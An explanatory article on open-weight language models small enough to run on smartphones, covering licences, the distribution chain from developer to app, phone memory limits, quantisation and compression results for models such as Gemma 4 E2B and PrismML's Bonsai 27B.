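# Open-weight AI models that run on phones: technical limits and the safety trade-offs of release

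## What an open-weight phone model is

An open-weight phone model is a language model that runs on an ordinary smartphone without a network connection, and whose developer has published the trained weights for anyone to download. One example is Gemma 4 E2B, which Google released in April 2026. Anyone can download it for free, retrain it, and share altered copies without telling Google.

Most people use language models through an app that sends what they type to a company's data centre, where the company runs the model and sends back the answer. This lets the company watch for abuse, quickly replace the model or close an account. Open phone models differ in two ways, which disputes about them often treat as one. Running the model on a phone gives users privacy, because the company no longer sees the conversation. Publishing the weights ends the company's control over the model, so users can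 remove its safeguards.

A model counts as phone-sized if it runs within the memory that a current phone lets one app use, roughly 1 to 6 GB.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a very large calculation. Training sets the numbers in it, which are called parameters, or weights. Google DeepMind built Gemma 4 E2B, and its model card (the technical summary a developer publishes with a model) lists 5.1 billion parameters in total. The main calculation uses 2.3 billion of these, and the rest fill lookup tables. The "E" stands for "effective" and refers to the 2.3 billion. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has the files and software to run them can use the model.

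The model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Gemma 4's vocabulary holds about 262,000 of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The software draws one using these probabilities (Google DeepMind recommends limiting the draw to the 64 most likely tokens), adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

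A model generates a reply in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which is possible because they are available from the start. The user sees no output until prefill ends, so a long document delays the first word.

In the second phase, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the phone usually has to read the model's weights again for every token.

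In both phases, the model computes intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The software stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token of the conversation, and Google warns developers to budget memory for it on top of the weights.

Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions. They also use fine-tuning for refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests but does not remove knowledge from the model. Google publishes both pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4, so people can download the model as it was before instruction tuning.

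### Open or closed, phone or server

Whether the public can download a model's weights is one question, and where the model runs is another. Together they give four cases.

| | Runs on a phone | Runs on servers |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone can download the weights** | Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | GLM-5.3 |
| **The developer keeps the weights** | Gemini Nano | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Gemma 4 E2B needs a phone with 6 GB of memory and the larger E4B needs one with 8 GB, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*. Many mid-range phones have enough memory to meet these requirements.

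Google told Android developers in April that Gemma 4 was the foundation for the next version of Gemini Nano, and that code they wrote for one would work on the other. But apps never receive Nano's weights. Nano runs inside AICore, an Android service that takes a prompt from the app and returns text. According to Google's Android developer guide, *Gemini Nano*, AICore also downloads and updates the model and applies safety filters to its inputs and outputs. The weights are stored on the phone, but Android's permissions and Google's decision not to publish them keep them closed. Google also decides which phones get which version. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, counted seven phone models with official support for Nano 4 in late August, four Pixels and three Samsung foldables.

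GLM-5.3 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its public repository, *GLM-5.3* (2026), holds 753 billion parameters and takes up 756 GB, many times what a phone could load. A university or company with its own servers can run and retrain it as freely as a hobbyist can retrain Gemma.

Users of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, only exchange text with the company's servers, so OpenAI can set conditions on access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of breaking into software. Z.ai had similar worries about GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for about two weeks while vetted partners tested the model. Once it published the weights, a registration rule could no longer have controlled who used the model.

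### Open weights, open source and licences

Journalists, including those at The Decoder, often call models like Gemma 4 "open source". The term comes from software, where source code is what programmers read and edit. Weights are more like a finished program, because they are the output of training and nobody can tell from them what went in. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, therefore requires more than weights. Its 2024 definition of open source AI also requires the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

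Gemma 4 does not come with its training data. Google DeepMind says only that the data includes web documents, code, mathematics and images, in over 140 languages, with a cutoff of January 2025 and some filtering of illegal and personal material. Outsiders can change the model, but without the data they can't rebuild it or search the training text for the source of an odd answer. Google is fairly careful to describe the models as having "open weights" and to use "open-source" only for the licence.

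That licence is Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. It lets anyone use the model for any purpose, including commercial ones, modify it, and distribute the original or a modified version. It also covers any patents the contributors hold on the work. People who pass the model on must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. Users pay no fee, have no duty to report, and face no list of forbidden uses. Using Gemma 4 for fraud is still illegal, but the licence gives Google no grounds to object. The grant is irrevocable, so Gemma 4 would remain available under these terms even if Google released a later Gemma under stricter ones.

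Google released earlier models on stricter terms. To download Gemma 3n, its previous phone model, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, users had to log in and agree to Google's own usage licence. Google promised to process requests immediately, so this step recorded users' consent but did not vet them. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) treated the move to Apache 2.0 as the launch's most consequential commercial signal, because the old terms had kept some businesses away.

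GLM-5.3's licence falls just short of open source. The Italian technology firm noze reports in *GLM-5.3* that the licence is almost word for word the MIT licence, a standard permissive text, with one added condition. A company that sells access to the model as a service, and whose group takes in more than $10 billion in any twelve months, must first pass a security review whose scope Z.ai decides. This condition breaks the Open Source Initiative's definition because it makes a use depend on the developer's discretion. For anyone smaller, noze notes, the licence works like MIT.

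### From the developer's upload to the phone

Until it uploads Gemma 4 E2B, Google alone controls the model and can test it, retrain it or hold it back. Google DeepMind reports that it ran its safety tests on every size of Gemma 4 without external filters, and that the models produced few violations of its content policies. Those results apply to the files Google uploaded and may not hold for models that other people make from them.

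Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, directs people to Hugging Face, Kaggle and Ollama to download the model. These sites are the second point of control. They can take a file down or require users to fill in a form before downloading it, as Hugging Face did for Gemma 3n. Neither step affects copies that people have already made, and copies appear quickly. For example, i2so's *gemma-4-E2B-it-litert-lm* on Hugging Face is a user's mirror of the phone-ready version, and it would stay up if the original were taken down. By the time Gemma 4 launched, Google counted more than 100,000 variants of its Gemma models.

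Next, somebody has to convert the model, because the standard files suit servers and laptops, while a phone needs a single file in a format its software can read. Conversion usually includes quantisation, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Most users can use a ready-made conversion. For example, LiteRT Community's *gemma-4-E2B-it-litert-lm* includes a general file of 2.59 GB and separate builds for particular chips, among them Google's Tensor G5 and a Qualcomm phone chip. Whoever does the conversion has full access to the weights and can change them before converting the model.

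Mayol (2026), an independent developer, described doing this in *Gemma on Android* for an app that names the foods in a photo of a plate. He fine-tuned Gemma 3n to return a list of foods, then converted the result on his own computer. The conversion took about 30 minutes and shrank the model from about 11 GB to 2.7 GB. It had earlier run out of memory on a machine with 31 GB of memory, until he gave it 72 GB of disk space to use as overflow. With the wrong version of one software library, the conversion finished without an error, but the model produced nonsense. A converter can therefore also damage a model by accident, and only someone who tests the converted file will notice.

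The file then needs a runtime, the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic on the phone's main processor, its graphics processor or its NPU (neural processing unit, the part of the chip built for neural networks). Examples are Google's LiteRT-LM, llama.cpp, which volunteers maintain, and MLX, which Apple wrote for its own devices. A runtime's developers could in principle make it refuse weights that the original developer hasn't approved. Mayol ran both Google's official conversion and his own retrained model on his Pixel 8 Pro without being blocked. Since the code of LiteRT-LM and llama.cpp is public, anyone could remove such a check from them.

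The last component is the app. Its developer writes the standing instructions that precede every conversation, decides whether to filter questions and answers, and chooses which model file to load. Google's app for trying Gemma 4, AI Edge Gallery, is free on Android and iPhone. App stores can inspect and remove an app, but the weights are generally too big to fit in the app's package. Mayol had to copy his into the app's folder separately. A store that examined only the package would therefore not see the model. The phone's owner can also use a computer and a cable to put a different file in the same folder.

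Gemini Nano is designed without these openings, because Google or Android handles the model from training to filtering and the app developer writes only the code that calls it.

### From LLaMA to Bonsai

Phone keyboards had long used small neural networks to suggest the next word. General-purpose language models followed in early 2023, when hobbyists compressed LLaMA, which Meta had meant for researchers, and ran its smallest version on a Pixel phone with llama.cpp. Google put the first Gemini Nano on the Pixel 8 Pro at the end of that year. Only Google and selected partners could build on it until May 2025, when Google published documentation that opened it to other developers' apps (Heise, *Gemini Nano*). An updated version arrived with the Pixel 10 that August, and developers could use it to summarise, proofread and describe images (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025, *The latest Gemini Nano with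 on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs*). Among open-weight models, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3n* (2025) could take in text, images and sound, up to 32,000 tokens at a time. Gemma 4, released on 2 April 2026, raised that limit to 128,000 for the phone sizes.

On 14 July 2026, Google released a build of Gemma 4 E2B for the AI processor in its Pixel phones. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) covered the release as a step away from the cloud. On the same day, PrismML (2026), a start-up that grew out of the California Institute of Technology, released Bonsai 27B. It made the model by compressing Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from its usual size of about 54 GB to 3.9 GB. Bonsai 27B generates 11 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro and is also free to download under Apache 2.0.

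Bonsai matters for release decisions because Alibaba's model ended up on a phone without any further work by Alibaba. A developer who publishes weights for servers also makes them available to anyone with the skill to shrink them. PrismML plans to work on Google's Gemma series next, according to The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*. Very large models would still not fit on a phone, since the 753 billion weights of GLM-5.3 would take up more than 100 GB even with as few bits per weight as Bonsai.

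## How much model fits in a phone's memory

While a model runs, a phone's main memory has to hold the model's weights, the KV cache and some working space. The operating system lets one app use only part of that memory, so a model can be too big for a phone even when its weights are smaller than the phone's total memory.

### The size of the weights

A byte is eight bits, so the size of the weights follows from two numbers:

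*size in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8*

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits. Quantisation often brings this down to 4, which cuts the size to a quarter.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |

The phone-sized range tops out at 6 GB, which holds about 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each or about 12 billion at 4 bits, not counting the memory needed for the KV cache.

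Real files are somewhat larger than the formula suggests. According to PrismML, a good 4-bit build of a 27-billion-parameter model takes 18 GB, or 5.3 bits per weight. This is partly because quantised files also store scaling factors, which turn the small whole numbers back into usable weights, and partly because many builds keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. PrismML's own 1-bit Bonsai 27B takes 1.125 bits per weight. One 16-bit scaling factor for every 128 weights would account for the extra 0.125 bits. At 1.125 bits per weight, the formula gives 3.8 GB, close to the 3.9 GB that PrismML reports.

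### How much memory an app gets

The graphics processor, modem, camera and security hardware typically reserve between 0.5 GB and more than 2 GB of a phone's memory, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory Limiter*, a technical document for phone makers. The operating system and all the open apps share the rest. If a single app takes too much, Android can close dozens of smaller apps to make room, according to *Prioritizing Memory Efficiency* (Yuan, Pai and Lam, 2026). When users go back to those apps, they start slowly and may have lost the user's place.

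Android 17 therefore caps the memory of each app. The cap depends on the phone's memory and on whether the app is on screen.

| Phone's memory | Cap for an app on screen | Cap for an app in the background |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 2 GiB | 1 GiB |
| 6 GB | 4 GiB | 2 GiB |
| 8 GB | 5 GiB | 3 GiB |
| 12 GB | 8 GiB | 4 GiB |
| 16 GB | 10 GiB | 5 GiB |

A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB. When an app passes 90% of its memory cap, Android slows it down and starts to take memory back. If the app still exceeds the cap, Android shuts it down. Pixel phones had the caps first, and in August 2026 Google announced on Android Developers, its site for app makers, that more manufacturers would adopt them over the coming year.

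Android exempts one package, the phone's default service for running models on the device, from its memory caps. A model built into the phone can therefore use memory that an open-weight model inside a downloaded app cannot.

Apple does not publish a table of app memory limits. Its developer documentation describes a function, *os_proc_available_memory*, that returns how much more memory an app may use at that moment. Apple warns that the limit can change while the app runs and may not match the phone's physical memory. Developers can request a higher limit, but only on some iPhone models.

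The figures for how much memory an iPhone app can use come from developers outside Apple. PrismML puts it at about 6 GB on a 12 GB iPhone. *iPhone app memory limit seems capped to 6GB*, a post on Apple's forum, reports a measured limit of about 6,144 MB on both an iPhone 17 Pro Max with 12 GB and an iPhone 16 Pro Max with 8 GB, even after the developer requested the higher limit. If that holds generally, the newer phone's extra 4 GB lets people keep more apps open but does not let any one app run a larger model.

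Gemma 4 took up about 4.4 GB in that developer's app once it had loaded, which left roughly 1.7 GB for everything else. The developer had to shrink a graphics buffer from 512 MB to 64 MB to keep iOS from killing the app during a test with an image, a video and sound. According to *memorystatus kills*, a copy of Apple's notes on its kernel, the system kills a process as soon as it goes over its hard memory limit.

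Models that run inside a web page have much less memory available. Another developer's bug report, *WebKit.WebContent killed by jetsam*, includes a log of iOS killing a page at 2,048 MB on an iPhone 17 Pro that still had plenty of free memory.

### What a long conversation costs

The weights take up the same space however long the conversation gets, but the KV cache grows with every token. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention looks back at the earlier tokens for the ones that matter to the current one. Every earlier token has a key, which is a list of numbers that the model compares with the current token, and a value, which is a list of numbers that carries the token's information forward. Several attention heads do this side by side, and some models let groups of heads share the same keys and values. The memory that each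 token needs is therefore:

*bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number*

The 2 is there because the phone stores both a key and a value.

Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, give the figures for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba that they ran on two phones, a laptop and a Raspberry Pi. It has 28 layers. Each layer works with 1,536 numbers per token and divides them among 12 heads, so the head size is 128. The 12 heads share two sets of keys and values, which makes two key-value heads. At 16 bits, each number takes 2 bytes:

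*2 × 28 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 28,672 bytes*

The key-value cache takes 28 KB per token, counting 1,024 bytes to the KB. A conversation of 2,048 tokens needs about 59 MB, far less than the 0.75 GB that the weights take at 4 bits. At 32,768 tokens, the longest text the model accepts, the cache needs 0.94 GB, more than the weights. It would need 5.6 GB at that length if each of the 12 attention heads kept its own keys and values instead of sharing them.

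Tummalapalli and colleagues limited every device to 2,048 tokens so that the cache would take the same amount of memory on each. That is around 1,500 English words for the question and answer together, so their results describe short exchanges. Summarizing a 25,000-word report takes nearly the whole 32,768-token window. On a 4 GB phone, the weights and a full cache take about 1.7 GB, which is slightly under Android's cap for an app on screen and far over the cap for an app in the background.

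Larger models leave less memory for text. Bonsai 27B accepts up to 262,000 tokens, but a phone very likely cannot hold that many. On an iPhone, the model's weights leave only about 2 GB of the 6 GB memory budget. For all 262,000 tokens to fit, each could take at most about 8 KB, less than a third of what a token takes in the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

The problem is worse for agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in many steps. PrismML notes that an agent may call the model hundreds of times, and that each call carries context and feeds into the next. Instructions, web pages and earlier results accumulate in the cache unless the app removes them. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) gives an example of an agent with two skills and 4,000 tokens of input. At Qwen's rate, that input would take 115 MB before the agent had written anything.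 Once the cache fills its budget, the app has to drop or summarise earlier text, and the model can no longer use the dropped text.

People also tend to leave an agent working while they do something else, and Android then applies its lower cap for background apps. On a 12 GB phone, it starts taking memory back at 3.6 GiB (3.87 GB). An app that held Bonsai's 3.9 GB of weights in ordinary memory would pass that point even with an empty cache.

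The formula assumes that every layer keeps every token and stores each value at 16 bits. In recent models built for phones, not every layer keeps every token, and values are stored at fewer than 16 bits, so the caches can be considerably smaller than the formula predicts.

### Running a model from flash storage

Phones have far more flash storage, often 128 GB or more, than main memory. Weights can stay there in a file because they do not change while the model runs. If an app maps the file, the operating system copies each piece into memory when the app first needs it. Android Developers' *Fundamental concepts* distinguishes this file-backed memory from anonymous memory, which has no file behind it. The system can discard a piece of a mapped file when memory runs short and read it again later.

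Unlike the model's weights, the KV cache has no copy in a file, because the model creates it during the conversation. Android can compress the cache but does not move it to flash. Android Developers' *Monitor memory usage* says this is because constant writing would wear out the flash and because flash is slow.

Reading weights from flash is also slow. Decoding each token requires reading the weights again, so an iPhone that runs Bonsai 27B at 11 tokens a second has to read 3.9 GB of weights 11 times a second, or about 43 GB a second. Fast phone storage reads roughly 4 GB a second, so Bonsai would produce about one token a second if the weights had to come from flash each time.

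*LLM in a flash* (2023), a paper from Apple, describes a method for reading less data from flash storage. It applies to models in which most of the numbers inside a layer are zero for any given token, so the weights that multiply those zeros make no difference. The method predicts which weights will matter and loads only those. It also keeps recently used weights in memory and stores related ones next to each other, because flash is faster at reading long stretches. This let the researchers run models up to twice the size of the available memory. The method depends on those zeros, and many later models use a different internal function that produces few of them.

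Google applies a narrower version of this idea to Gemma 4 in its LiteRT-LM runtime, which maps the model's large lookup tables from storage and keeps the main weights in memory. Each token needs only a small part of the tables, so the phone reads little from flash. Google reports that Gemma 4 E2B runs in less than 1.5 GB of memory on some devices, although the general model file is 2.59 GB.

When an app nears its memory cap on Android 17, the system first discards memory-mapped data that the app has not changed, including a model's weights. The app then has to read the weights from flash again, which makes the model very slow but avoids a crash.

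Google Play will add a stricter memory test in February 2027. On an 8 GB phone, an app should use no more than 2.25 GB while on screen, according to The Next Web's *Google will limit how much memory Android apps can use* (2026). That is less than half of Android 17's own cap. Google may make apps that exceed Google Play's limit harder to find in the store or restrict their updates. Techzine's *Google Play sets limits on Android apps’ memory usage* adds that Google will judge apps by the 90th percentile of their memory use over 28 days, so an app can exceed the limit in up to a tenth of measurements.

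The test counts only anonymous memory. It leaves out mapped files and memory private to the graphics processor, as Android Developers' *About memory management* explains. An app that maps its weights could therefore pass with a 4 GB model, while an app that copies the same weights into ordinary memory would fail. Android Authority's *Google's upcoming app memory limits could help budget phones run smoothly* (2026) found it unclear how Google's rules would apply to apps that run AI models locally.

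### How much memory people's phones have

The most comprehensive data on phones in use comes from AnTuTu (2026), which makes a popular app for testing phone speed. In the second quarter of 2026, 40.0% of the phones in its sample had 8 GB of memory and 35.8% had 12 GB. Another 9.5% had 6 GB, 7.6% had 4 GB and 6.2% had 16 GB. The figures describe Android phones, since nearly all the phones in the sample had eight-core processors, which iPhones do not have.

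These shares give a rough idea of how many people the term "phone-sized" covers:

| Model | Memory the phone needs | Share of AnTuTu's sample |
|---|---|---|
| A model of about 1 GB | 4 GB | 99% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 6 GB | 91.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 GB | 82% |
| A model that uses the full 6 GB | 12 GB | 42% |

The true shares are probably lower, especially further down the table, because people who test their phone's speed tend to own better phones. Google tells game developers that a "massive portion" of players worldwide have phones with only 4 or 6 GB of memory. Almost everyone with a recent smartphone can therefore run a 1 GB model, but only a minority of Android users can run a 6 GB one. Open-weight models can still run on more phones than some built-in assistants. Android Authority reports that Google's Gemini Intelligence features require at least 12 GB of memory.

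Phone memory varies widely with price. Phones that cost $600 or more averaged around 11 GB in December 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025* (2026). The average for all phones sold that month was 8.4 GB, a gigabyte more than a year before. 4 GB is still common in cheap phones, and mid-range phones usually have 8 GB again, according to *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026), which summarizes research by the market analysts TrendForce. TrendForce expected the average to reach only 8.5 GB in 2026, so growth has almost stopped.

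The reason is price, which has risen because memory makers have moved production to the chips that AI data centres use, leaving less for phones. A 12 GB module of fast phone memory cost manufacturers an estimated $40 to $50 in 2025 and $145.90 in the second quarter of 2026, according to PhoneArena's *Google to limit memory usage by Play Store apps and games*. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated that the price of the older type found in cheap phones rose by at least 70% in that quarter alone. Cheap phones are affected most because memory makes up so much of their cost. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* put memory and storage together at 43% of component costs in early 2026 for a typical phone with a wholesale price under $200.

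Manufacturers have responded by putting less memory in phones. IDC (2026), another market research firm, warned in February that a phone that would have had 12 GB a year earlier might now come with 8 GB at the same price. The base versions of Google's flagship Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL also have less memory than the models they replaced, The Next Web reports. By August, IDC was reporting that manufacturers were dropping phones under $100 from their ranges, and it expected people to keep their phones longer.

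Mobile DRAM prices rose more slowly in the third quarter, but TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) forecasts that they will level off at a high price by the end of the year and that supply will stay tight into 2027. For now, developers who want to put a more capable model on most people's phones will have to fit it into the memory those phones already have.

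## Making models smaller by compression and design

Developers can fit a more capable model on a phone by compressing an existing model, usually by quantisation, or by designing a model so that less of it has to be in memory at once. Gemma 4 E2B uses both methods.

### Quantisation step by step

Four bits can represent only 16 values, far too few to cover all the weights in a model directly. Quantisation software therefore divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scaling factor. It stores each weight as a whole number of steps, and the scaling factor is the size of one step.

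Suppose a group contains the eight weights in the first column below. The largest, ignoring signs, is −0.70. If the stored numbers run from −7 to 7, which fits in 4 bits, the step is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. The software divides every weight by 0.10 and rounds to the nearest whole number, so 0.31 becomes 3 and 0.04 becomes 0. When the model runs, the phone multiplies each stored number by the step, so the weight that was originally 0.31 becomes 0.30.

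| Original weight | After 4-bit rounding (step 0.10) | With three values (scale 0.43) | With one bit (scale 0.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| −0.12 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.27 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.43 | −0.27 |
| 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 0.19 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.27 |
| −0.27 | −0.30 | −0.43 | −0.27 |
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.27 |
| **Average error** | **0.02** | **0.125** | **0.16** |

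The average size of these weights is 0.27, so 4-bit rounding changes them by about 7% on average. The other two columns show much coarser rounding. With three values, each weight becomes minus the scale, zero or plus the scale. Here the four smallest weights become zero, and the scale is the average size of the other four. One bit keeps only each weight's sign, and the average error is 59% of the weights' average size.

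A model can still work despite errors like these because each layer adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The remaining error passes into the next layer.

A 16-bit scale shared by a group of eight weights adds 2 bits per weight, which would bring the 4-bit version above to 6 bits per weight. Sharing the scale among 128 weights adds only 0.125 bits per weight, but a larger group is more likely to contain an outlier. If the −0.70 in the example were −7.0, the step would grow to 1.0 and the other seven weights would all round to zero.

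Leaving the most sensitive weights at higher precision helps, but it means a compressed model's name can understate its average number of bits per weight. A widely used "2-bit" version of Qwen3.6 27B averages 2.8 bits per weight, according to *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf*, PrismML's model card for one of its own compressed models. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a "1.58-bit" model whose whole file averages about 6.47 bits per parameter because its large table of word representations stays at 16 bits. File size is a better guide than the name to whether a model will fit on a phone.

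### Rounding after training, or training for it

The procedure above needs only a finished model, so anyone who downloads the weights can do it. It works very well at around 4 bits. PrismML ran Qwen3.6 27B through 15 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, tool use and vision. The original averaged 85.07, and an ordinary "4-bit" version, which really uses 5.2 bits, averaged 84.99.

Below that, the losses grow quickly and unevenly. The "2-bit" version averaged 72.73. Its score on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 93.4 to 88.9, but its score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition fell from 93.3 to 57.5. Competition problems need long chains of reasoning, in which an early mistake can make every later step wrong. A user who tried the compressed model on a few factual questions would probably not notice the decline.

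The alternative is to account for low precision during training. The training software keeps a precise copy of each weight but uses the rounded version to make predictions. It then adjusts the precise copy to reduce the prediction error and rounds again. Over many repetitions, the precise copy can cross a rounding threshold, changing the rounded weight from, say, 0 to +1, while training adjusts the other weights to compensate for the rounding.

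A tiny change to a precise weight usually leaves the rounded weight unchanged, so the training software can't use calculus to work out which way to adjust the precise weight. The usual fix, called a straight-through estimator, ignores the rounding when calculating the adjustment. This is an approximation, but it works well enough in practice.

Training for low precision needs data and expensive computers, and at 4 bits it may not be worth it. In PrismML's tests, a version of Google's Gemma 4 31B trained for 4 bits lost 1.2 points, more than Qwen lost from ordinary rounding. The case for it is stronger at one or two bits. BitNet, an earlier family of models, used low-bit weights from the start of training. A developer can also adapt a finished model, which is far cheaper than training a new one.

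### Bonsai 27B

For Bonsai 27B, PrismML kept the design of Qwen3.6 27B and changed how the weights are represented. In both versions it released in July, each group of 128 weights shares one 16-bit scale.

In the one-bit version, each weight is either plus or minus a scale shared by its group. This takes 1.125 bits per weight, including the scale, and the model takes up 3.9 GB. The other version also allows zero. A choice among three values carries log₂3, or about 1.585, bits of information, so each weight takes about 1.71 bits, including the scale, and the model takes up 5.9 GB.

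That 5.9 GB was a theoretical size. The software available in July stored each three-valued weight in a 2-bit slot, which left one of the four possible codes unused and brought the model to about 7.2 GB. Tighter packing is possible, since five three-valued weights have 243 combinations and so fit in one byte, which has 256 possible values. But only the one-bit version fitted within the roughly 6 GB that an iPhone gives one app, so PrismML advised against putting the three-valued version on a phone.

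These are the scores that PrismML published for the two versions:

| Tests | Qwen3.6 27B | Three-valued Bonsai | One-bit Bonsai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| Overall | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

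PrismML says its one-bit model retains 90% of the original's performance. That is correct as a ratio of scores, but users might notice a larger loss than this figure suggests. The average shortfall from a perfect score grew by about 60%, from 15 points to 24.

The company also wrote that tool use "stays within a few points of full precision". Its own figures don't support this, since the average score fell 6 points in the three-valued version and 14 in the one-bit version. squ0sh's *Bonsai-27B-mlx-1bit*, a user's copy of PrismML's card for the one-bit version, gives the two tests behind the average. On BFCL, which checks whether a model writes correct calls to outside functions, the score fell from 77.1 to 70.7. On τ²-Bench, in which the model has to help a simulated customer over a whole conversation, it fell from 82.9 to 61.3, so the failure rate more than doubled. The phone version of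 Bonsai is therefore weakest at the kind of work PrismML most wants it to do.

Still, Bonsai performs much better than one would expect from simple rounding. At 3.9 GB, it beat the 9.4 GB "2-bit" version by more than 3 points overall and scored 87.1 on AIME 2026, compared with 57.5 for the larger version. The Decoder reports that Apple and other companies are testing PrismML's models for speed, power use and performance.

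Evidence from outside PrismML is thin. On the discussion page for its *Bonsai-27B-gguf*, one user called the one-bit version "phenomenal", while another reported that the three-valued version had become much worse at Russian and slipped into English. These are anecdotes, but compression can damage abilities that a developer never tested, and none of PrismML's 15 tests measures Russian.

### Newer versions and longer tasks

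In September, PrismML released a three-valued successor made from the newer Qwen3.8 27B. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reported an average score of 83.9, which is 98.2% of the original Qwen model's 85.4, and described this as practically "lossless".

*Ternary Bonsai 2 27B* (9bow, 2026), a summary of the white paper on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, describes what PrismML changed. The company left 0.1% of the parameters at higher precision, which added only 52 MB. Better packing brought the actual file down to 5.93 GB, or 1.76 bits per weight. PrismML also "rotated" the weights in blocks of 1,024, which means replacing them with scaled sums and differences of one another. This spreads out the outliers that distort a group's scale. With two weights, 8 and 0, the rotation gives (8 + 0) ÷ √2 and (8 − 0) ÷ √2, which are both about 5.7. One shared scale can represent the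 new pair exactly, and reversing the rotation recovers the original weights.

PrismML presented the rise from 95% to 98.2% as a narrowing of the gap. As 9bow notes, the two percentages come from different base models and different sets of tests, so they don't measure the improvement precisely. 9bow also found the white paper's results on long tasks much less impressive than the average.

PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, published in November with an improved version, shows how large that weakness was:

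| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working at a command line) | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks across several apps) | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| τ³-Bench (helping a simulated customer) | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |

On DeepSWE, another programming test, the original model scored 30.1 and Bonsai 2 scored zero. Bonsai 2 lost nearly half the original's score on AppWorld, compared with 2% on the September average.

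Both can be true because small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one bad step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 60% of such tasks. At 97% per step, it finishes about 22%. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so the effect is usually milder, but average scores on short tests will still understate how much compression hurts performance on long tasks.

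Bonsai 2.5 recovered most of the loss without getting bigger. It scored 27 on DeepSWE, and PrismML says it also loops and overthinks less. Since three-valued weights of the same total size could do far better, much of the loss must have come from how PrismML converted the model.

Few phones can benefit from this yet. The weights take 5.9 GB, and PrismML measured about 1.3 GB of additional working space for the first Bonsai. A similar amount here would bring the total to about 7.2 GB, above the iPhone's limit of about 6 GB per app, yet PrismML lists the iPhone among the devices that run Bonsai 2.5. The smaller Bonsai 2 models, released in October with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, suit phones better. At 1.76 bits per weight, 9 billion parameters would take about 2 GB.

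### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Ordinary training text shows the student only which token came next, whereas the teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 10%, so the student learns that "Sydney" is a more plausible mistake than "banana".

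The training software measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*divergence = sum over all tokens of teacher's probability × log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)*

If the student gives the two cities 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23, using natural logarithms. At 85% and 15%, it is 0.01, and it is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Developers who can't see a teacher's probabilities can train the student on the teacher's written answers instead, so a closed model can also serve as a teacher.

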